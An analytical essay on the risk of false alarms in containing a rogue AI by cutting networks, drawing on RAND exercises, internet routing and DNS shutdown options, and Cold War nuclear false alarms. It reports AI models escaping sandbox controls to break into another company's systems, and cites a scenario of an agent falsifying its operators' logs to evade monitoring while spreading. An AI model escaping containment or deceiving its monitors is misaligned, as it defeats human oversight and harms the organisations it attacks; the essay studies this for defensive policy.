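# False alarms and the cost of mistaken internet-scale AI containment

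## What it would mean to contain a rogue AI by cutting networks

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside anyone's control. Containing it means stopping it from spreading or acting, whether or not anyone also removes it. If the system were copying itself from one computer to another over the internet, one way to contain it would be to cut the links between them. This could be as small as unplugging one data centre or as large as trying to bring down the internet worldwide. Hospitals, banks, power companies and the people responding to the emergency depend on the same links, so a government that cut them would do a great deal of harm. It would probably have to decide before anyone could be certain that a rogue AI existed.

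In 2025, RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran four exercises that put people in roughly this position. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how officials, former officials and analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. The players first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They had to recommend a response although nobody could tell them who was behind the attack. They learned only in the second round, set a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out and were spreading through computer systems around the world.

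The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. An attack from China would be an act of war and called for moves to forestall China around Taiwan, whereas a rogue AI called for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. It would be very hard to do both, so they looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown, and they did not know what to unplug first. They wanted a playbook, agreed in advance, for who takes which emergency step on which signal. They also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive preventive action, even if it was itself disruptive. Officials in that frame of mind might cut networks over a false alarm, but the exercises cannot show how often, because the rogue AI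 in the game was real.

A small version of the problem occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got around the controls that kept them off the internet during a security test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). That month, two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

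### How the internet joins up

Each internet provider, university or cloud company runs its own network, and no central office sets the routes between them. Networks learn how to reach one another through the Border Gateway Protocol, or BGP. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, the neighbours pass the announcement on, and routers further away choose a path from the announcements they receive. If a network withdraws its announcements and no other path exists, its addresses become unreachable. The system relies largely on trust, because routers generally act on a neighbour's announcement whether it is right or wrong. A few very large carriers, the Tier 1 networks, form the core of the internet. They own lines in several countries and can reach the entire internet by exchanging traffic with each other free of charge.

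Operators can also use routing to make an address unreachable, which engineers call blackholing. When an attacker floods a server with traffic, the operator may announce a route for the server's address that leads nowhere, and routers that accept the route discard all traffic to that address. This protects the rest of the network, but legitimate visitors can't reach the server either. An operator could do the same to an address where a rogue AI was running. The mechanism has no check that the operator has picked the right address or that the announcement stays inside the operator's network.

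The domain name system, or DNS, translates the names people use into the numeric addresses routers need, through a hierarchy of servers. The root servers, at the top, direct an enquiry to the servers for an ending such as ".org", which direct it to the servers for the particular site. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers, which run as nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Most lookups never reach the root, because servers lower down keep recent answers for a while and reuse them.

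The internet's routes and names depend on physical cables and buildings. An internet exchange point is a place where many networks connect to each other. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, cites counts of 1,000 to 1,500 active exchange points and more than 600 submarine cables in use or planned. Despite these large numbers, traffic is highly concentrated. By one estimate, 50 to 70 per cent of all internet traffic in 2016 passed through a cluster of data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia.

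### From one paused run to a worldwide cut

The smallest step is to pause a single run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the rule OpenAI adopted for this after the July incident. Automated monitors alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or evaluation immediately. Stopping when in doubt is a sensible default when a mistaken pause leaves some of a company's computers idle for a while. OpenAI can also apply the rule easily, because the run is on machines it controls. Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, describes the same rule but cautions that strong AI systems run across many computers, so they cannot be shut off at a single point.

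The next step is to shut down a whole data centre. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider this fairly simple engineering, provided that the AI runs only in data centres and someone has identified which ones. If it has spread to personal computers, they are unsure that any shutdown is feasible, and tracing the copies might be effectively impossible.

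Getting legal authority to disconnect a rogue AI may take longer than the engineering work. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that American officials could not currently cut the electricity to a rogue system both lawfully and quickly. If the companies involved do not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. The paper ranks the possible responses in six steps, from monitoring up to disconnection from the electricity grid, and forced network disconnection is the fifth, above closing the facility. Officials would have to reach many private companies to block every network path into a building, and one missed path would leave the AI online. Even a quick order fails if the system can set itself up elsewhere before anyone detects it and issues the order.

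The next step up from isolating a single facility is to segment a national network. Operators divide it into parts that no longer exchange traffic, or they cut the country off from its neighbours. This protects the parts the AI has not reached, so it helps only if someone knows which parts those are. A cut in the wrong place causes as much disruption as a correct one and still lets the AI spread. The largest step is to withdraw routes worldwide.

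### Could anyone shut down the whole internet?

Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, examines whether the United States could do this alone and at short notice. The same paper considers two other last resorts, detonating nuclear weapons in space to wreck electronics and using specialised AI programs to hunt down the rogue one. Vermeer supposes that the AI is spreading globally, or soon will be, and that someone has already determined that it poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic danger, so the scenario leaves out the question of whether the alarm is real. Even under these generous assumptions, each of the three methods looks like only a partial solution.

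One way to cut the networks is to attack the routes. If every Tier 1 carrier withdrew its route announcements at about the same time, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. The US government would need control of almost all those carriers at once, though most of them are probably foreign, and the carriers would have to be able to act quickly. The AI would also have to be unable to piece together good routes through smaller and private networks. Vermeer doubts this last assumption in particular, since a capable system might configure new routes through machines it already controlled. Operators' safeguards against accidental outages would also get in the way, because monitoring systems would detect a routing anomaly of this size and would probably trigger automatic rollback or filtering.

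Attacking the domain name system looks more tractable. Nine of the 12 root server operators have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But if all 13 root servers were switched off, most sites would still load on the first morning, because servers across the internet answer from stored copies of the root's records until those copies expire. Lookups would fail as the copies expired, and Vermeer expects that most would be failing after about a day. An AI could keep using numeric addresses or its own stored list of names, so the measure might well hinder people more than the AI.

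That delay makes disabling the name system a poor way to stop a fast-moving AI. It would also limit the harm from a false alarm, because officials who realised their mistake within a few hours could restore the root servers before most users noticed. Withdrawing routes would not give officials that time to correct a mistake.

The remaining option is to disable the network physically. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and certain groups of submarine cables would disrupt well over half of internet traffic. Trying to cut off the rest would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and nearly unanimous international agreement. Traffic would still flow over satellites, domestic lines and large content companies' private links, so the AI's communications would slow down but not stop.

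None of these measures removes the AI. People would have to do that separately, and organise the work without the internet. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable and that governments would do better to arrange coordinated local and national responses beforehand. A worldwide shutdown would harm everybody whether or not the AI existed, and its benefit would be incomplete even if the AI did exist. That is a reason to demand stronger evidence for a shutdown than for a fully effective measure.

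### Automatic breakers and deliberate escalation

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, is somewhat less discouraged. A network shutdown need not be complete to disrupt an AI, on this view, although copies would probably go on spreading. Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes according to how much infrastructure they interrupt:

- Class 0 covers targeted measures up to the closing of one facility.
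- Class 1 restricts critical infrastructure in a serious way, for instance by shutting down cloud regions or segmenting networks.
- Class 2 is the emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure on a wide scale, including power and production, and would probably disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people.

A worldwide internet shutdown does not fit neatly into this scheme. Gruetzemacher lists network shutdown under Class 1 and the decoupling of infrastructure across borders under Class 2. The harm looks closer to Class 2 because so much now runs over the internet, including industrial control, finance, public safety and traffic control, which Vermeer mentions.

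The framework also distinguishes two ways of triggering a measure. A circuit breaker is an automatic stop, set up in advance and designed to reset quickly. Stock exchanges halt trading this way when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a safety reading goes out of range. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents, such as many AI systems interacting faster than people can supervise them, where breaking the connection may end the trouble. Gruetzemacher recommends escalation against an AI that is actively resisting, with officials authorising each step deliberately and holding it until they have verified that the threat is gone.

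Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to fail safe, so that the system disconnects if the breaker itself is compromised. This guards against a rogue AI that disables the alarm, but it also means that a fault in the breaker can cause a shutdown when there is no rogue AI. That risk is acceptable for one facility but plainly not for a country's power supply. Gruetzemacher accepts this, writing that circuit breakers generally suit Class 2 badly "given the severity of consequences that false positives could yield". Class 2 should wait for extremely confident verification and approval from the highest political authority. The one exception is a breaker with an extreme threshold, for cases where people have already lost the ability to carry out containment themselves.

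The default under uncertainty therefore reverses as the response escalates, from OpenAI staff who must stop the run to Class 2 officials who must leave the power on. Gruetzemacher doesn't address how anyone would become sure, because the framework excludes detection and verification. Gruetzemacher argues that the response should work even when both work poorly. That is plausible for Class 0, where mistakes do little harm, but hard to reconcile with Class 2, and Gruetzemacher concedes in a footnote that high confidence may not come quickly.

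Choosing between a breaker and escalation is similarly difficult because it requires first knowing whether the AI is malfunctioning or resisting. The players in RAND's exercises wanted a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack but did not have one.

Gruetzemacher proposes that a class of containment is warranted when the damage from the incident exceeds roughly what the containment itself would cause. This rule helps when officials can see the incident, but if they suspect there may not be one, they also need to factor in the probability that it is real.

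### Four ways the decision can turn out

Officials can cut networks or leave them running, and a rogue AI may or may not be spreading at the time.

| | Officials cut networks | Officials leave networks running |
|---|---|---|
| **A rogue AI is spreading** | Correct stop | Miss |
| **No rogue AI is spreading** | False alarm, with a mistaken disconnection | Correct inaction |

A false alarm is a signal of a rogue AI campaign when there is none. If staff recognise it in time, the result is correct inaction, and they lose an anxious half-hour. Cutting networks because of a false alarm is a mistaken disconnection. That term also covers cutting the wrong networks, which can happen during a real emergency. The country then suffers the effects of the shutdown while the AI keeps operating elsewhere.

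A miss is a real event that raises no alarm, or whose alarm somebody dismisses. It can happen even when nobody is careless. Colgan and colleagues imagine an AI agent that spends several weeks breaking into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while feeding falsified logs to the firm that runs it, so the firm's own monitoring shows nothing. Colgan and colleagues also describe a slower failure, in which people see the signs but cannot agree quickly enough that the system is out of control. If they eventually act, the outcome falls between a correct stop and a miss, and how bad it is depends on what the AI did in the meantime.

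People can also disagree afterwards about whether an alarm was false. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found no agreed definition of "loss of control" and warned that this could encourage people to raise false alarms. Some definitions cover any harmful failure of human oversight, while others require that there be no clear way to regain control. Stix and colleagues instead propose three degrees: deviations, which are fairly easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is hard to contain; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and ends in events such as human extinction. If an agent escapes from a test and breaks into one company's servers, an alarm would be correct under a rule for pausing runs but false under a rule for cutting off a country, unless the agent is also spreading.

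## Nuclear early warning: the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

No government has run an alarm system for rogue AI long enough to learn how often it goes wrong. The best substitute is probably the record of American and Soviet systems for detecting a nuclear missile attack. The officers who ran them had minutes to judge whether a warning was real, and none of them had ever seen a real attack. They could help start a war by believing a false warning, or let their country's forces be destroyed on the ground by dismissing a real one. The American record is unusually good because the government has declassified many of the memos that officials wrote to each other within days of the alarms.

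### Two kinds of sensor, three kinds of conference

American early warning relied on infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket motor soon after launch, and ground radars, which then track the missile itself. Other hot or bright things can trigger a satellite's sensors, but the radars would then find no missile. An officer who saw a launch on one kind of sensor and nothing on the other therefore had good reason to doubt the warning. But this check took time, because the radars would detect a missile several minutes after the satellites did. A land-based missile needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and a submarine-launched one could arrive much sooner.

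Four command posts used the warning data. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, judged whether an attack was under way. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), in Nebraska, controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The other two were the Pentagon's command centre and its alternate in Maryland. The satellites and the main radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four posts. The other radars sent data only to NORAD, which sent its analysis to the other posts. So for a submarine attack, an officer at SAC could compare NORAD's analysis with the direct data.

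When something suspicious appeared, the posts held one of three levels of conference call. Duty officers dealt with most signals in a missile display conference. If a threat looked possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order first steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would bring in the president. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), reports how often each level was reached.

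| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of 3,850 missile display conferences in those 18 months, 3.8 per cent concerned a possible threat. The four threat assessment conferences equalled 2.7 per cent of the possible threats, or about one for every 960 display conferences. None of the four led to a higher-level conference, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

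Each level seems to have filtered out nearly everything that reached it, but the proportion that got through differed greatly by cause. Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with radar detections. In October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, picked up what seemed to be a falling rocket body, and in March 1980 a Soviet training launch had an unusual predicted path. The other two began with false data inside NORAD's computers. NORAD's spokesmen thought that computer and communications faults produced false data only two or three times a year, or perhaps three to five times over the whole period. Two of these faults led to a threat assessment conference, as did two of the roughly 147 possible threats that the sensors detected. This comparison is rough because nobody kept records of the computer faults before June 1980. Still, even if there had been ten times as many faults as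 NORAD thought, a fault would have been about three times as likely as a detection to reach the second level. A plausible reason is that the false data entered the system after the point where officers usually sifted the sensors' detections.

Threat assessment conferences also took place before the 1979 false alarm. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sat in on many of them. One in June 1978 lasted seven minutes and ended when NORAD found a computer mistake in a radar system. Odom (1978) told Brzezinski in *Daily Report Item* that it was the third conference that year.

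Even a warning of a single missile could be hard to dismiss. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon put Odom on a call because the Mount Hebo radar showed, "with high confidence", a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off the coast. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the duty officer should technically have started a higher-level call that included Brzezinski and the defence secretary. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that Odom found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes left. Two days later the cause was still unknown, and Odom (1979) reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation had made a falling object a less probable explanation, but Hart and Goldwater gave it as the cause a year later.

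The March alarm was easier to resolve. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) describes launches from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, whose possible impact area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers held a conference call, which ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom thought the officers could perhaps have avoided the call but were prudent to hold it.

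### 9 November 1979: a test on the live display

In November 1979 NORAD was testing its new computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack. On the 9th the simulated attack somehow passed into the live warning display, and from there it went automatically to the other command posts. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the episode to Carter in a memo preserved in *NORAD False Alarm*, by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979). It gives elapsed times:

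- **At the first alarm,** NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was spurious. They began the alerting and checking procedures for a mass raid, and the Pentagon's command centre called a threat assessment conference.
- **Within 60 seconds,** officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed things that could not have been there in a real mass attack, because they also received data directly from the sensors.
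- **After about a minute,** NORAD's own staff began to see the inconsistencies. Their display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none. The satellites were also working and showed no launches to match.
- **Within six minutes,** the conference concluded that the threat was false. Officials saw no need for a missile attack conference.

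According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters had taken off by then, along with the national airborne command post, a plane from which the president could direct a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces themselves reacted. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) says American bomber and missile forces were on full alert, and Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) says bomber crews went to their planes. Brown told Carter in a top-secret memo that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered increased alert measures for any nuclear force. Brown had an interest in reassuring Carter, but the memo was top secret and Carter could check it, so Brown's account seems the better evidence on this point.

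The popular explanation, that a technician loaded the wrong training tape, is also doubtful, and the National Security Archive calls it a distortion. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that nobody had managed to reproduce the failure and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Brown's explanation did not satisfy the White House. Carter wrote on it that this was "a serious mistake" and that Brown should have reported it immediately, and Brzezinski's deputy called it an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball", according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*.

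### Which alarm woke Brzezinski?

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, later defence secretary, who heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles. Odom then rang back to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

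The National Security Archive's 2012 account and Global Issues both date the three phone calls to 9 November 1979. That date fits badly, because other accounts place that alarm in mid-morning, Washington time, and officers resolved it in under six minutes, which leaves little time for three calls. The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at about 2:26 a.m. and lasted half an hour, with displays showing 200, 220 and 2,020 missiles. In a memo that the National Security Archive quotes, Odom wrote that he had monitored the call and found it "eerie". However, Gates's version ends with exercise tapes in the computer, a detail that belongs to the November alarm. The 3 October call also came in the small hours, but concerned one missile. Brzezinski or Gates may have merged two or three nights into one.

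The date matters because this story is the main evidence that any of these alarms came within a minute of reaching the president. On 3 June, officers at every command post doubted the data within minutes. If Brzezinski was preparing to recommend retaliation that night, he was doing so well after the people closest to the sensors had stopped believing in the attack.

### 3 and 6 June 1980: a faulty chip

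The first sign of trouble came on 28 May 1980, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the one in Maryland showed 9,000 for about as long. It was over too quickly for anyone to act. The fault returned on 3 June. Brown's memo to Carter of 7 June, published as the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and Hart and Goldwater's report together give this sequence:

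| Minutes after the first display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display showed 2 submarine-launched missiles, and seconds later 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC's duty controller sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and the duty officer called a missile display conference |
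| Shortly afterwards | The Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles that had all already landed, and the duty officer moved up to a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ended |
| 33 | SAC ended its alert |

The displays showed 220 missiles as having landed, but the officers reading them were unharmed, which must have helped them doubt the data. They also had better reasons for doubt. The sensors showed no launches, and the numbers differed from post to post and followed no pattern that a real attack would produce. SAC's staff had telephoned NORAD early on and learned that it had no sign of a launch. Hart and Goldwater report that every post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong.

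They escalated anyway. The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, according to Hart and Goldwater. But the standing instructions for such a conference included getting the Pacific Command's airborne command post ready to fly. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack, and stayed in the air for several hours. The national airborne command post also taxied into position, but a senior officer held it on the ground, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) passed on for Carter.

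Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the error, and it recurred. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6, and Maryland's showed 2,020. NORAD had installed a program to catch a repeat of the fault, but it did not work in time, so SAC's crews again ran to their aircraft and started their engines. NORAD said at once that it had no confidence in the displays, and this time officers did not escalate the matter to a threat assessment conference, as the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records. SAC's staff had known for three days that the equipment was producing imaginary missiles, but they still followed the procedure and took 17 minutes to stand down.

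Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent integrated circuit in the equipment that prepared NORAD's messages for the other posts. NORAD sent these messages continuously to check that the lines were open. They had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the faulty circuit replaced some of the zeros with twos. This explains the missile counts of 2, 200, 220 and 2,020, but not obviously those of 6 or 9,000. NORAD could not see the false numbers because its own display received data by another route and it had no display of its outgoing messages.

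The message format seems to me a more serious mistake than the cheap chip, which received most of the publicity. Designers can plan for chip failures, but this format allowed a single failure to turn a harmless line check into a report of a nuclear attack.

### 26 September 1983: five missiles

The Soviet alarm of 1983 is at least as famous as the American ones of 1979 and 1980 but much less well documented, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from recollections that became public in the 1990s. Just after midnight on 26 September, a new satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty in a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

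Petrov later gave several reasons. He thought an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense. He knew the system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radars had not confirmed an attack, but this was weak evidence in the first minutes because radar cannot detect a missile below its horizon. He also said he had never been certain and that the odds had felt about even. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds in line with a satellite's view of an American missile field probably caused the alarm.

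His first reason, that a real attack would be larger, would have failed on 9 November 1979. The simulated attack on NORAD's display was a mass raid, designed to look real, so an officer who relied on the size of the attack would have believed it. American officers recognised it as false by comparing the display with the sensors. The same reasoning could also lead an officer to dismiss a real attack that began with a few missiles.

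A Soviet launch would have required a decision by the Soviet leadership, so Petrov's decision was not the last barrier. He had no authority to launch anything, and his report went to superiors who had their own access to warning data. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) overstates his role when it says that only a doubting officer stopped the Soviet Union from firing back. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that one source of warning could never have been enough for a decision to launch. The mission had an obvious motive to say so, but its general point about the chain of command is sound.

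Nobody can reconstruct how Petrov's superiors would have reacted if he had reported the alarm as real, but the report would have reached them at a very bad moment. In June 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had warned an American envoy that the two countries were approaching a "dangerous 'red line'" of war through miscalculation (National Security Archive, 2013). On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Petrov removed one step from a path that might have led to war, though it's hard to say more than that with any confidence.

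### From counts to a yearly probability of war

Several researchers have tried to turn the counts of false alarms into a probability of accidental nuclear war. The simplest version assumes that serious false alarms arrive at random, on average λ times a year, and that each has a probability p of leading someone to launch. The chance of at least one mistaken launch in a year is then 1 − e^(−λp), which is close to λp when λp is small. Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences in 18 months, which gives an estimate of λ for the United States of about 2.7 a year. The probability p is harder to estimate.

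*Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) treats a false alarm as dangerous if officers need longer to resolve it than leaders have before they must decide. Most alarms end quickly, but some take longer, and more of these become dangerous if missiles can arrive sooner or leaders plan to launch on warning. By this measure, the alarm of 3 June 1980 looks worse than the one in November 1979, because officers took half an hour to resolve it, even though they doubted it early.

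Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) built a fuller model in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, combining the rate of false alarms, the probability that the two countries are in a crisis and the probability that leaders mistake an alarm for an attack and launch. Their estimates of the annual probability of inadvertent nuclear war range from well under 0.1 per cent to several per cent, depending on the assumptions. At the highest estimates, such a war would probably happen within a lifetime, though at the lowest a country might go centuries without one.

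Most of the yearly risk that a false alarm causes a launch can come from crises. Suppose, for illustration, that a false alarm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a launch in calm times and a 1 in 100 chance in a crisis, and that one month a year is a crisis. With 2.7 false alarms a year, the yearly probability of a launch is about 0.25 per cent, and 90 per cent of that comes from the crisis month.

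There are good reasons to expect such a difference. Leaders who already expect an attack need less evidence to believe in one. Their forces may be on alert, so fewer steps remain before a launch. The other side may also be watching. In 1980 journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see the American precautions, respond with their own and set off a chain reaction. An official replied that he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as the American ones. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the alarms, adds that if a Soviet missile test had coincided with a computer fault, officers would have had something real on their sensors to match the false display.

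The record is little help in choosing p. No threat assessment conference in 1979 or 1980 led to a missile attack conference, but there were only four. If each had had an even chance of going further, all four would still have stopped short about 6 per cent of the time. The record also contains few alarms during a severe crisis. False warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some of them involving NORAD, did not start a war. That is mildly reassuring, but a handful of cases is too few to distinguish a probability of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000. I would use the models to identify what matters, mainly time and tension, and put very little weight on the final figure.

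### Repairs, and more false events

Before November 1979, NORAD's staff had recognised the danger of testing on a live system and recommended a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. The funding came after that month's false alarm. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, puts the cost of a separate test centre at $16 million. Anyone who tests dangerous scenarios on connected equipment, including an AI laboratory, runs a similar risk.

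After June 1980, NORAD changed the line check to an ordinary test message that contained no missile count. It added a display of outgoing messages and programs to confirm that they matched the input. NORAD's commander had to release every warning. The command posts also kept a telephone line open to each other, so that an officer who saw a strange number on the screen could ask the others about it.

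The rules for acting on a warning also changed. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Now, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also ordered commanders not to move forces on computer-generated warnings unless sensor data confirmed them. Requiring this check was probably the most useful of the changes, since it would have kept the crews in their barracks on both days in June even with the chip failing.

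However, each added check takes some of the time bomber crews need to escape. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) explained to Carter why SAC reacted so readily. In the 1950s and 1960s, SAC had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air. By 1980 it kept them on the ground, so crews had to respond to any warning, however unlikely, or risk losing the aircraft before they could take off.

GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) found that, despite these repairs, "the false events have not stopped". NORAD's computers and those of other commands still did not process data identically, so two posts could in principle show different information even without a fault. An uninterruptible power supply for the central command post was still two months away. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of American nuclear policy, wrote that warning failures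 continued after 1980 but did not trigger alert measures. If he was right, the repairs were still valuable because fewer of the errors led anyone to act.

### Did the system work, or was it lucky?

Officials mostly concluded that the system had worked. Brown told Carter in November 1979 that the errors had been caught before they could "cascade in a dangerous way". Hart and Goldwater wrote that the machines had produced false information but people had judged it correctly, and they denied that the country had been anywhere near nuclear war. They considered SAC's decision to start the bombers' engines a sensible precaution. Sending a bomber on an attack required many further steps under senior civilian and military control.

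This argument is stronger than critics sometimes allow. Officers noticed that the radars were empty because the system's designers had deliberately given them two kinds of sensor and direct lines to both Nebraska and Washington, so they did not have to rely on luck. The system also required stronger evidence for actions that were harder to reverse. A duty officer could start engines on a weak signal because another officer could stop them a few minutes later, but nobody could launch a missile on that basis.

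Sceptics argue that the false alarms could have been more dangerous in other circumstances. Wright points out that in November 1979 tensions were fairly low, communications were working and no unrelated launch confused the radars. Sagan thinks officials were too quick to blame a chip or a tape for problems in how they had organised and designed the system. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on the Soviet Union, complained at the time that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". Brown privately told Carter on 7 June 1980 that he considered the situation "very serious", but six days later he recommended telling the press that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information.

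"No chance" goes far beyond what anyone could have known from a few peacetime alarms. But I think the officials were largely right about a single fault on an ordinary day, and the Brzezinski story is too uncertain to change that view. Luck played a larger part in what the system never had to face, such as a fault during a real crisis or a false display that coincided with a real launch.

Even the harmless precautions had consequences abroad, and within a week the American computer error behind the November alarm had led to a diplomatic quarrel with the Soviet Union. Five days after the alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as the opening of a propaganda campaign. Shulman thought that the Americans could hardly blame the Soviet Union for worrying.

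Independent sensors and an easily reversed first step protected the officers of 1979 and 1980, but both would be hard to reproduce when responding to a rogue AI. A Soviet missile could not edit NORAD's radar data, but the AI that Colgan and colleagues imagine falsifies the logs that its own operators rely on, so a second monitor that reads the same logs would add very little. Pausing a training run is about as easy to undo as starting a bomber's engines, but cutting off a cloud region does its damage while officials are still finding out whether they were right.

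In June 1980 Brown worried about the opposite danger. He wrote that he was determined that repeated false alarms should not "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first. The officers had become good at recognising false data on their screens, and an enemy who knew this might have tried to send them some.

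## Stock exchange halts triggered by bad data or bad rules

Stock exchanges provide evidence of what happens after a system acts on a false alarm, which the nuclear cases can't provide because the officers always stopped short of a full response. Exchange computers halt trading in individual shares thousands of times a year without waiting for a human decision, and several times they have done so because of bad data or a badly designed rule.

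### How American exchanges halt trading

American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 22.6 per cent in one day. A market-wide breaker stops trading in all shares and share options. The trigger is now a fall in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, from the previous day's close. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by representatives of exchanges and trading firms, sets out the rules:

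| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7 per cent | 15-minute halt, once a day | No halt |
| 13 per cent | 15-minute halt, once a day | No halt |
| 20 per cent | Closed for the day | Closed for the day |

The exchanges chose these numbers after setting earlier ones both too high and too low. The original triggers were a bad rule because they were fixed numbers of points on the Dow, which became smaller percentages as the index rose. By 27 October 1997, the 350-point trigger amounted to a fall of only 4.5 per cent. That afternoon, accurate price data set off the breaker, which stopped trading for half an hour. Prices fell further when trading resumed, and 24 minutes later the 550-point trigger closed the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, found little evidence that the market had been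 running short of buyers.

The exchanges then raised the triggers to 10, 20 and 30 per cent. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 the Dow dropped about 9 per cent, too little to reach any trigger, and rebounded within minutes. The exchanges treated this as a miss and lowered the triggers to their present levels.

They also introduced short pauses in single shares, under a scheme called limit up-limit down, which the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes. Computers average the price of a share's trades over the previous five minutes to get a reference price, and set a band around it. For shares above $3, the band is 5 per cent either way for large companies and 10 per cent for most others, with wider bands for large companies near the close. Nobody can trade outside the band. If the best offer to buy reaches the top of the band, or the best offer to sell reaches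 the bottom, and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

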